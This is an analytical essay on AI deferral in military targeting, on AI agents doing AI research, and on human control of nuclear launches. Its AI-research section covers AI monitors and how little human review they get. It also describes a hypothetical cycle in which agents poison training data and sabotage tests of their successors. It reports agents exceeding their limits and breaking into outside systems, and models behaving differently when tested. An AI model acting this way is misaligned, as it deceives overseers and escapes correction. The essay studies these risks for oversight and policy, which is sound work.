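Even a commander with plenty of time needs enough judgement to see that a plan is wrong. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue that officers develop this judgement through education, experience and repeated independent decisions, and that it fades when commanders defer. They build on the nineteenth-century Prussian war theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who used the term *coup d'œil* for a commander's ability to grasp quickly what matters in a confused situation.

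They also warn that if many headquarters use similar AI systems, their staffs will tend to overlook the same surprises, and that political choices can be built into the software, where commanders no longer recognise them as choices. In Lavender, for example, the score that made someone a target determined in practice who counted as a member of Hamas.

The argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60–80% of the time, even when these were demonstrably wrong. This is evidence of automation bias at a given moment, but it doesn't show that commanders get worse over the years. The Military Academy study gives some reason to expect less of this bias among soldiers. The simulator tests of airline pilots are closer to what a commander does, but nobody has run a comparable test on commanders.

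Loss of skill does not explain the failures in Gaza and Iran very well either. By the officers' accounts, Israeli intelligence staff still knew how to investigate a suspect, and American commanders saw the warnings and bypassed them. Officers whose first job is to approve dozens of names a day are at greater risk, since they may never learn to build a case against one suspect.

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat want military academies to train officers to challenge AI recommendations, commanders to keep a written record of their reasoning, and headquarters to retain methods that work without computers. A written record is practical for a campaign plan, which a commander may have days to consider, but much less so for single targets. At ten minutes each, written reasons for 1,000 targets would take 167 hours, and officers in a hurry would soon be copying the same paragraph. For single targets, a ministry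 would do better to limit how many one officer may approve in a day.

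## AI research handed over to AI agents

AI companies are handing much of the work of developing AI to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The companies publish more figures about this than armies do about targeting. The handover also bears directly on misalignment, because the agents help build and test the models in which people would need to notice it.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, follow the handover of AI research to AI agents through three stages: doing the research, reviewing it, and deciding what to research and release. They work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for hidden misalignment. Their figures come mainly from the companies, which choose what to disclose and how to measure it.

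### Doing the work

As of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the share was in the low single digits before February 2025. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, agents did 5.7 days of work for every day worked by the research staff.

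Anthropic's engineers added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The independent evaluator METR spent August to October 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, mainly by helping researchers. AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

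Outsiders cannot fully check this estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

Other tests also suggest that agents do much of the work but cannot yet replace researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and that OpenAI described people as still central. In an experiment reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to discover a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the published technique's gains.

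### Reviewing the work

Anthropic uses AI monitors to look for harmful behaviour in transcripts of its agents' actions. The monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise these, and people read about 50, or one in 2,000.

The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so Pistillo and colleagues calculate that there are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. By that estimate, people read between one in a million and one in two million of them. OpenAI's figures imply a higher share for its coding agents, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000.

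These shares understate how much of the agents' work people see, because they cover only dedicated safety review, and engineers also look at the work of the agents they direct. The Anthropic figure applies only to the company's most-used internal platform, and a separate system checks actions before agents carry them out. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, this system blocked at least 20,000 actions in August, about 0.002% of more than a billion.

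Even so, 50 transcripts is a tiny sample. If they were chosen at random, a given kind of misbehaviour would have to appear in about 1.4% of all transcripts for reviewers to have an even chance of seeing it in a given week, by the formula from the ministry's example. The monitors instead pass on the cases they rank as most serious, so reviewers are much more likely to see blatant misbehaviour but much less likely to see anything the monitors mistake for normal work. The monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch.

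Nobody has published a test of how well the human reviewers handle the cases that reach them. Anthropic says it did not evaluate that step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work. Reviewers may also be slow to act. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person started looking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run for another two and a half hours.

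Pistillo and colleagues warn that reviewers clearing 50 flags a week would need years to get through an incident that produced 5,000. The calculation shows how little spare capacity there is if thousands of flags need human judgement at once. As a forecast, it is too pessimistic, because the filters already dispose of nearly 100,000 flags a week and a company would assign more reviewers in an emergency.

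Anthropic examined past failures of its claude.ai website and found that an AI code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them, all of which its engineers had missed. Refusing AI review would therefore mean accepting some failures from ordinary bugs that the company could have prevented. The finding tells us much less about whether AI review would catch sabotage by an agent that knows what the reviewer looks for.

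People also cannot check the agents' work by reading all of it. OpenAI used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that one person reading full-time would need about 3,500 to 4,500 years to read what the agents wrote. A computer could check that proof, so people didn't have to. Most AI research has no comparable check, particularly when the question is whether a model has the right aims.

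### Deciding what to research and release

People still set the broad direction of research and make the most consequential decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model. The companies have delegated this stage the least, but Pistillo and colleagues think this is beginning to change. They base this on the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

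An agent "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves. The 26% is therefore not the share of decisions that Claude makes, and Anthropic found no area of the work in which Claude was fully autonomous. Some of the jump may come from the six-level scale, because a task on which Claude's role grew only slightly counts in full if that growth moved it into "leads".

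The measurement also depended on AI. According to IT之家, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from internal records, had Claude study how staff carried them out, and had a separate Claude model rate the level of automation. This may be the only practical way to classify so many tasks, but it means that people rely partly on Claude to learn how much work they have delegated to it.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude chooses the next step in an investigation better than its researchers do. It had several models propose a next step at 129 moments when a researcher's choice had sent the work off course. A Claude model that could see how the session turned out judged the proposals. The best model from April 2026 proposed a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model from November 2025. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well,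 the models' proposals were better only about 20% of the time.

If these rates are typical, always following the model would usually give the better step only if researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments. Premise 1 of the single-case argument, that the machine is demonstrably better at decisions of this kind, therefore did not hold for research judgement in the spring of 2026. It may hold soon, since the models are improving quickly.

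Human approval can also become a formality well before then. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial by Anthropic researchers in which AI agents had secret instructions to favour a particular option, and the people they advised chose that option 86% of the time. Anthropic has told investors that it is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions as agents do more of the research, but has not said which decisions.

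### Why each step makes it more expensive to stop

The slow stages of a process limit how fast the whole process can go, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes people 100 days (60 for the work, then 25 for review, then 15 for decisions), and agents do each stage 20 times as fast.

| Stages handed to AI | Days per project | Projects per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 3.7 |
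| Work | 43 | 8.5 |
| Work and review | 19 | 19 |
| Work, review and decisions | 5 | 73 |

While humans still do everything, handing review alone to agents would raise the company's output from 3.7 projects a year to 4.8, so insisting on human review reduces output by about one project a year. Once agents do the work, insisting on human review reduces it by more than ten. Similarly, the loss from keeping decisions in human hands rises from less than one project a year to 54.

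In this example, each handover makes the next more attractive even though the agents never improve and nobody loses any skill, so the process is a ratchet. This mechanism is different from deskilling and works much faster. There are already signs of it. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and Pistillo and colleagues quote its finding that Claude sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input.

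No company would reach the table's 73 projects, because many experiments take days to run however quickly an agent designs them, and computing power is limited. The ratchet also works only if the agents have to wait for people. A company can avoid the delay by letting the agents carry on and reading a sample of their work afterwards, as Anthropic does with its 50 transcripts. People can then stay in the process with almost no loss of speed, but they find out about a problem only after the agents have acted.

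### The misalignment cycle

Pistillo and colleagues worry most about what they call a misalignment cycle. It would work as follows:

1. A company lets AI agents do much of its research without realising that they are misaligned.
2. The agents influence how it trains the next model, for instance by tampering with the training data or holding back research on alignment.
3. They also sabotage the tests, so the company does not notice that the new model is misaligned too.
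4. The company puts the new model to work on its successor. This model is more capable, so it is better at both kinds of interference.

The ministry's AI strategist could hide its own faults, but it did not design its replacement. AI research agents do design their successors, so buying a newer system would not help. Suppose that each new generation of models has a 1% chance of becoming misaligned without anyone noticing. If misaligned models always passed on their aims undetected, the chance that the current generation was misaligned would be about 10% after ten generations and 26% after thirty. If independent tests caught the inherited fault half the time, and the company could then train a sound model, the chance would level off at about 2%. Even a mediocre test is therefore very valuable if the agents cannot influence it.

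Nobody has observed a full cycle, but some of the conditions for one already exist. In 2026 agents from all the leading companies exceeded their limits, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' systems. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Standard alignment tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. Agents already generate some of the data and environments that companies use to test other models, and they help analyse the results.

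The claim that agents will take over the remaining decisions is still a prediction, which Pistillo and colleagues say the companies expect to come true in 2027 or 2028. The claim that a misaligned model would shape its successor is also a prediction. A model that breaks a rule to finish a task may not have lasting aims that it would try to pass on, and sabotage would have to survive many changes to data and methods that the model did not control.

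In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning.

Anthropic describes the same danger in *When AI builds itself*. It says that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as they build their successors, until people lose control. It also says the opposite could happen, with well-aligned models finding better methods of alignment than people have, or being wise enough to halt development if they cannot. Anthropic adds that people might not manage to build the tools to tell which was happening. As with the ministry, good results alone would not show the companies which it was.

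### Anthropic's six-week delay

A company that finds a problem in a new model can hold back its release but still use the model internally. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks arise during this internal use, because a misaligned model might try to poison its successor long before any release. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this recommendation because it hopes to do such work itself, but a test just before release cannot prevent harm that happens earlier.

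Anthropic recently showed restraint at an earlier stage, when it postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation given by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

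Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how soon powerful AI may arrive, modelled the six-week delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5–7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Amodei could still be right about how much Anthropic sacrifices. The company loses time on its largest training run, but its competitors carry on and its own smaller experiments continue, so a delay can set one company back substantially while barely slowing the field.

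The estimate leaves out whatever Anthropic achieves in those six weeks. If Anthropic finds a way to detect misalignment that it would otherwise have missed, the delay could be worth far more than two or three days. Waiting likewise helped the ministry that postponed deferral only if an audit was under way.

### Why the companies continue

Competition is one reason developers hand AI research over to AI agents. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing everyone together. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but that stopping alone would mainly change which developer was ahead.

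This looks like one of Parfit's each-we dilemmas. Each company may better achieve its own aims by continuing, whatever the others do, but all of them might do better if they all slowed down. Anthropic's offer resembles Parfit's remedy, since it depends on enough others doing the same. Verifying this is difficult because, as Anthropic points out, a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

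Lifland quotes Amodei as saying that pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's reasons include that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland wants the United States to pause as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

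They disagree mostly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will require many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead. If a year or two of careful work were enough, he would have less reason to insist on an agreement with China.

The companies also expect AI to help with safety work. In one Anthropic project, agents investigated whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers measured progress against the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

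This is an impressive result on a question central to oversight, and it gives a safety-minded company a reason to delegate. But the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Agents do best when they can check their progress against a score. Much of alignment research has no such score, because a deceptive model may look just like a sound one. AI could therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research. A misaligned agent would also have the most to gain from doing a subtly bad job on safety research.

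### Different motives from a duty to save lives

The duty to defer rests on lives lost in the case at hand, so it hardly applies to most decisions in AI research. A commander who overrides an AI's better plan endangers particular soldiers within days, while an engineer who insists on reading an agent's code before it runs usually delays the company's work somewhat. Companies are still delegating research to AI agents quickly because it helps them compete. An army at war would face both the duty to defer and the pressure to compete, since its enemy may be delegating too.

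Some of the companies' reasons do concern lives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that he began as a biologist hoping to find better treatments for major diseases, including some that had affected his family, and joined the AI field because he thought AI would be the most effective way to speed up that work. If he is right, every delay means some patients die before a cure arrives. These patients are as real as the commander's soldiers, although nobody can yet identify them.

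The connection is looser than in the commander's case. A new treatment still has to go through trials, and Anthropic itself observes that more intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use. A week's delay in AI research may therefore delay a cure by much less than a week. The companies also profit from going faster, while a commander who chooses the safer plan usually has no such stake. That is a reason to examine their estimates of the benefits more closely, but it doesn't reduce the benefits themselves.

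Suppose that advanced AI would eventually save 5 million lives a year, and that Anthropic's delay postpones this by two and a half days. About 34,000 more people would then die. The delay is still worthwhile if it reduces the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people alive by more than about one in 230,000. Even if it postponed the benefits by the full six weeks, and 575,000 more people died, it would need to reduce that chance by only about one in 14,000.

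Nobody can measure a reduction that small, and a delay that improved neither alignment nor security would have no benefit to offset the lives lost. But if the companies' own warnings are roughly right, a few weeks of useful safety work could plausibly achieve a reduction of that size. Although the lives AI might save are a strong reason to develop it, they do much less to justify letting agents review their own work so that it arrives slightly sooner.

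## Decisions to go to war and to launch nuclear weapons

The United States and China have both declared that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have gone further than Anthropic, which has said only that it may reserve some research decisions for people. Their rule applies however well an AI system might decide, so it overrides any duty to defer to the system, even when deferring would save lives.

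### The commitments in 2024 and in late 2026

In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to a White House statement quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. China had previously resisted making a public declaration, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Neither country was about to give AI control of its nuclear weapons. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called human control "a good place to start" for two nuclear powers that led the world in AI.

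American policy covers more than the Lima statement. A 2024 White House framework forbids government agencies to use AI to remove people from "actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) still treats this as current policy. In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress similarly stated as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for people to take positive action in carrying out a president's nuclear decision. The act sets no penalty, but only Congress can change it, whereas a president can rewrite the framework alone.

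Presidents Donald Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026, but its terms are vague. The main account comes from the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said on television that the two had agreed AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". His remarks, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), do not mention nuclear weapons. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

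Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin did publish a joint declaration at the same summit. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that nobody can win a nuclear war and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that Putin said the summit would not force anyone to comply with its decisions.

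In September, the American and Chinese governments had been clearer about a smaller step, a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both announcing it. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work could matter more than another declaration, given how much experts in the nuclear-war survey thought secure links between leaders would reduce the risk.

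Daryl Kimball, who heads a US arms-control group, points out in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the principle of human control still has no agreed definitions, rules or means of holding anyone to account. He adds that the major nuclear powers have yet to commit to it formally.

### The steps before a launch order

A leader who orders a launch relies on satellites and radars to detect a possible attack, analysts to judge whether it is real, planners to prepare responses, and advisers to recommend one. The Lima statement covers only the final decision. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) observes that nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to identify missile launches or to select responses.

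There are good reasons to use AI for some missile-warning work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force to judge whether an object is a missile, based on its speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or notice that a sensor is failing. Technical faults have caused several nuclear false alarms, so catching these faults earlier could be very valuable.

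AI might also give leaders more time to think before a nuclear missile arrives, which usually takes less than 30 minutes. Amoroso and colleagues doubt this, because people would have to check the AI's conclusions. If software assesses a warning in one minute instead of the ten that analysts take, but officers then spend ten minutes checking its answer, the leader has one minute less than before. The check will take longer if the system cannot explain its answer.

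The American framework does apply to this earlier work, but it requires only a human "in the loop". DiNapoli objects that the phrase sets no minimum for what the person must do, and that its meaning depends on how the loop is defined. An officer who just passes on the software's assessment is arguably in the loop, just like one who studies the raw radar data.

The military has also discussed loosening the standard. In 2020 the general in charge of NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, told senators that some systems should move from a human "in the loop" to a human "on the loop", who supervises the machine. He wanted people to keep making the ethical decisions and did not propose automating nuclear launches.

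### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He told them it was a false alarm. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off high clouds as missile launches.

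Most accounts of Petrov's reasoning rely on interviews he gave years later. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which was new. Ground radars had not confirmed the launches, but they could not detect missiles below the horizon, so at first this was only weak evidence of a false alarm. He recalled thinking that the chance of a real attack was about even.

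Petrov had no authority to launch anything. If he had reported an attack, his superiors would still have had to decide what to do, and they might have doubted the warning too, so we can't say that he alone prevented a nuclear war. But he kept a false report from going further at a tense time, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner.

One good override does not show that overriding is better on average. Every warning of a nuclear attack so far has been false, so an officer who dismissed all of them without looking would have been right every time. A fair comparison would also need to include how often officers dismiss warnings of real attacks, but there have been no such warnings. Petrov later said that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, and that he believed they would have reported an attack. If he was right, the outcome depended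 on who was on duty.

Engineers could also build some of Petrov's reasoning into software, which can flag five missiles as an unlikely first strike and compare satellite data with radar. His case is better evidence that duty officers should have independent information and the freedom to doubt a warning than that human judgement is superior.

### The case for a more humane machine

Hill and Gerras (2026), who teach at the US Army War College, question whether human control is the humane choice. Their essay, *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, takes its title from a television comedy in which two workers fall behind a conveyor belt and hide the chocolates in their clothes. Hill and Gerras expect officers in a fast, AI-driven war to cope with too many decisions in similar ways. Officers might approve recommendations in bundles, accept them without scrutiny, or change the system's settings without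 permission so that fewer decisions come to them. The machine would then make most of the decisions while the officers appeared to be in control.

Hill and Gerras conclude that an AI designed to be sensitive to risks to people may make more compassionate choices than a person using an AI designed only to give advice. They support this with research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants to be less capable of complex thoughts and emotions when they believed an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them.

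If officers see the people on an AI-generated target list in the same way, that is a serious problem. But the research is about hiring, and an army could respond without removing the officer, by having people compile the list or by giving officers fewer targets to approve. Hill and Gerras also compare the AI with an overloaded person who relies on AI, so their argument has little bearing on a leader with time to think.

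The essay is about fast conventional battles, and nuclear weapons appear only in the journal's introduction to it. Its argument depends on a backlog of hundreds of targets, which would not arise for a president facing one launch decision. But the president would still be short of time, and a frightened leader with ten minutes to decide might well choose worse than a machine.

It is also unclear whether a nuclear state would want a compassionate machine. After a nuclear attack, retaliation would kill millions and save few of those already under attack, so an AI that minimised deaths would probably refuse to retaliate. An enemy who knew this would have less to fear from attacking. Nuclear states threaten retaliation because they think the threat prevents attacks, so this is another case where the best act may conflict with the best policy.

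A government might instead want a machine that is certain to retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. One possible reason is that an enemy who doubts that a leader would carry out a threat might believe that a machine would. This gives states a motive for breaking the ban other than saving lives in a particular case.

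### Evidence about events that almost never happen

The argument for deferring to AI in a single case requires an AI system that is demonstrably better at such decisions. No state has launched nuclear weapons in response to a warning, so nobody can compare the results of human and AI decisions. An army can test parts of the task, for example by replaying years of satellite data and counting the false alarms. But Amoroso and colleagues point out that high average accuracy does not rule out a rare false alarm. Researchers have also found inputs that fool AI systems but would not fool a person.

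Even a good warning system is hard to trust when attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is one in 1,000 each year and the system detects 99% of attacks. For each false-alarm rate, the table shows how far a leader could trust an alarm, and how long the system would have to run without a false alarm before experience alone gave 95% confidence in that rate.

| Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real | Years without a false alarm needed |
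|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 9% | 300 |
| 1,000 years | 50% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 years | 95% | 60,000 |

The accuracy a leader needs from the system depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Suppose that an immediate launch would save 5 million people if the attack were real, by destroying missiles the enemy had not yet fired, but would kill 100 million if the alarm were false. Launching would minimise expected deaths only if the chance of a real attack were above about 95%. On these figures, the system could give no more than one false alarm every 20,000 years or so, and nobody could confirm from experience that it was that reliable.

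Engineers could simulate thousands of years of warnings in far less time. But a simulation tests only for the kinds of error it includes, and the Soviet system failed because of an unusual reflection from clouds. A mistaken nuclear launch also cannot be corrected, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile, whereas US commanders were able to call off the boarding of the Chinese ship.

The same calculation counts against human leaders, since nobody has shown that a president can identify real attacks with 95% accuracy either. It is mainly an argument against launching on a warning, whether a person or a machine decides. Hill and Gerras could fairly reply that a machine programmed to wait would be safer than an impulsive leader.

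A state could get much of this benefit while keeping the ban by letting the AI delay a launch if it concludes that a warning is false. The AI could still never order a launch. Waiting usually does much less harm than launching by mistake, because a state with missile submarines can still retaliate later. However, an enemy who tricked the AI could stop the state from responding to a real attack.

### Advice on whether to go to war

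The Lima statement does not cover the decision to start a conventional war, which could turn nuclear. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, introduce 13 research articles on AI in decisions to use force. They describe two ways AI could affect these decisions. In the first, a machine acts by itself and starts a conflict. For instance, autonomous underwater vehicles from rival navies might clash, or software might strike back after a cyberattack. Bessent's phrase "major military actions" probably would not cover such incidents, although they could lead to a major war.

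In the second, AI systems give predictions or recommendations to leaders who still make the decision. Erskine and Miller cite reports that companies have already tested AI for predicting attacks by adversaries, and they consider a more direct role in decisions about war "imminent and inevitable". Such a role is plausibly imminent, given how widely armed forces already use AI for intelligence. But it is not inevitable, because governments can still control what advice reaches their leaders.

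Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake the fluent output of language models for careful moral judgement, and might then defer too readily and blame the machine for a war. In their view, these models cannot deliberate or seek the truth and only predict the next symbol. That claim is contentious, but their warning does not depend on it, because a leader could also be misled by a system that reasons very well from false intelligence reports or pursues the wrong aims.

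Advice can also narrow the options leaders consider, even when they still make the decision. Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, warns that commanders under pressure may receive "algorithm-generated menus of response options" that leave out more creative solutions. One psychological explanation, from Amoroso and colleagues, is that people tend to treat the information in front of them as complete, and their later judgements stay close to the first option they see. A president who receives a list of three air strikes is free to reject them all, but might not think of sending the enemy a private message.

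Human staffs also give leaders short lists of options, but a leader can ask a rival adviser for a different view. This helps less if all the advisers use the same AI system. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a crisis. These warnings are plausible, but much of the evidence behind them comes from other settings, such as aviation and target selection.

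A forecast of deaths would be especially powerful advice. Suppose an AI system predicts that attacking a rival now would kill 10,000 people, while waiting carries a 10% chance of a later war that would kill 200,000. Waiting leads to 20,000 expected deaths, so a duty to defer seems to require the attack. But if the true chance is 4%, waiting leads to only 8,000 expected deaths and is the better choice. Each war has its own causes, so past wars could hardly show whether 10% or 4% was right.

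The United Nations Charter prohibits the use of force except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation, whatever the expected number of deaths. A one-in-ten chance of a future war is not an armed attack, so even a correct forecast would not make the war lawful. A duty to defer to AI on decisions to go to war would therefore need much more than a record of planning operations well.

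### Whether a ban stops a ratchet or moves it

A fixed ban on handing a decision to AI can stop the gradual loss of human control at that decision. Each year of good results normally strengthens the case for handing over more, but the ban does not depend on results. It also means leaders do not have to debate whether to hand over the most dangerous decision during a crisis, when an impressive forecast might persuade them to make an exception.

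The pressure to automate the earlier steps remains, and the ban may even make them easier to hand over to AI, because officials can truthfully say that a person still decides. Suppose one AI system comes to detect launches, assess them and rank the responses. After enough years, few analysts may still be able to interpret the raw data. The president would still give the order, as the ban requires, but would have no independent way to judge whether there was an attack.

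Governments keep most of the details secret, so it is hard to tell how far they have integrated AI into military and nuclear systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says that AI is being integrated but that frameworks for managing it are not under way. If the Israeli officers' accounts of Lavender are accurate, human approval can remain in place as little more than a formality.

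It seems better to allow AI in early warning on strict conditions than to ban it there as well. A ban would stop the gradual loss of human control sooner, but states would lose software that might recognise a false alarm like Petrov's. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn human control into operational safeguards. For example, a state could require two different types of sensor to agree before it treats a warning as real, and have officers assess the raw data before they see the AI's conclusion.

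Kimball goes further and wants nuclear states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. If leaders did not have to decide before the missiles landed, they would have much less reason to use AI for speed at any step. But a state that waited could lose its land-based missiles in the attack. A country with submarines at sea could probably accept that risk, but one that relied on a few missiles on land would find it much harder.

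## What the cases share, and what kept people in control

Nuclear launches are unusual in having a firm rule that people must decide. In most of the other cases, people deferred more over time and by doing so lost oversight, fallback capacity, or independent information about results ("information" in the table).

| Case | What deferring gained | What people lost | Who noticed | Reversed? | What drove more deferral |
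|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | At least 12 pilots saved | Almost nothing | – | No need | Its record in the F-16 |
| Patriot | Apparently stopped all nine missiles engaged in 2003 | Oversight | An Army psychologist, 11 years before the deaths | Partly | Missile threats |
| AI in colonoscopy | More adenomas found | Possibly fallback capacity | Researchers | Unknown | Trial results, and perhaps liability later |
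| Airline autopilots | Probably fewer accidents | Some fallback capacity | Regulators | Partly | Safety, and less personal risk for pilots |
| GPS at sea | Much more accurate positions | Fallback capacity | Navy officers | Partly, after five to nine years | Accuracy and convenience |
| Lavender | Many more targets | Oversight | The officers using it | Partly, within months | Demand for targets |
| Maven in Iran | About 1,000 targets struck in a day | Oversight, then information | Reportedly commanders, who bypassed warnings | Partly | The pace of the war |
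| AI research | Perhaps twice the speed of progress | Some oversight | The companies | No | Competition |
| Nuclear launch | Nothing, because people still decide | Nothing known | – | – | Short warning times, at earlier steps |

Somebody usually noticed the loss, often early. Hawley warned about automated air defence in 1992, and the officers using Lavender knew how little they were checking. But most of the people who noticed couldn't change the policy, and the commanders in Iran, who could, were reportedly in a hurry. Changes tended to come from higher up or from outside. The head of the US Navy brought back the sextant, regulators made airline pilots practise, and American pressure helped to end the bulk generation of targets in Gaza.

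The table probably makes losses look easier to notice than they are, because it can include only those that someone noticed. An army that has lost its independent information may also fail to discover its other losses.

People kept the most control where they could easily practise and see errors, as fighter pilots can. A defence ministry does not get these advantages automatically, but it can create some of them.

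### Duty, liability and competition

A moral duty to save lives explains only part of this history. It fits collision avoidance and missile defence well. But the Israeli army wanted more targets, AI companies want to stay ahead of each other, and some airline pilots leave the autopilot on because an imprecise approach might count against them.

A remedy for one of these pressures can leave the others in place. Suppose every commander came to believe that the duty to defer is not conclusive. An officer who rejected the AI system's plan would still have to explain the extra deaths to an inquiry. If the ministry protected such officers by law, as Froomkin and colleagues considered doing for doctors, the enemy could still use AI in every operation. And if both sides agreed to use less AI, each commander would still be choosing between two plans, one of which leads to 40 fewer deaths.

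Competition is the hardest of these to remove. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that AI agents competing on price and speed may skip expensive safety checks, and proposes "safety floors", checks that nobody may drop to save time. The proposal is meant for commercial tasks such as financial transactions, where a government can impose safety floors on companies. Nobody can reliably impose them on rival armies.

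### Why institutions serve the people they need

People could lose control of their own government even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and because these institutions need people's work and thought. That need keeps them from neglecting people too badly for too long, but it weakens as AI takes over the work. Companies and officials could bring this about just by following their ordinary incentives, without any AI system seeking power.

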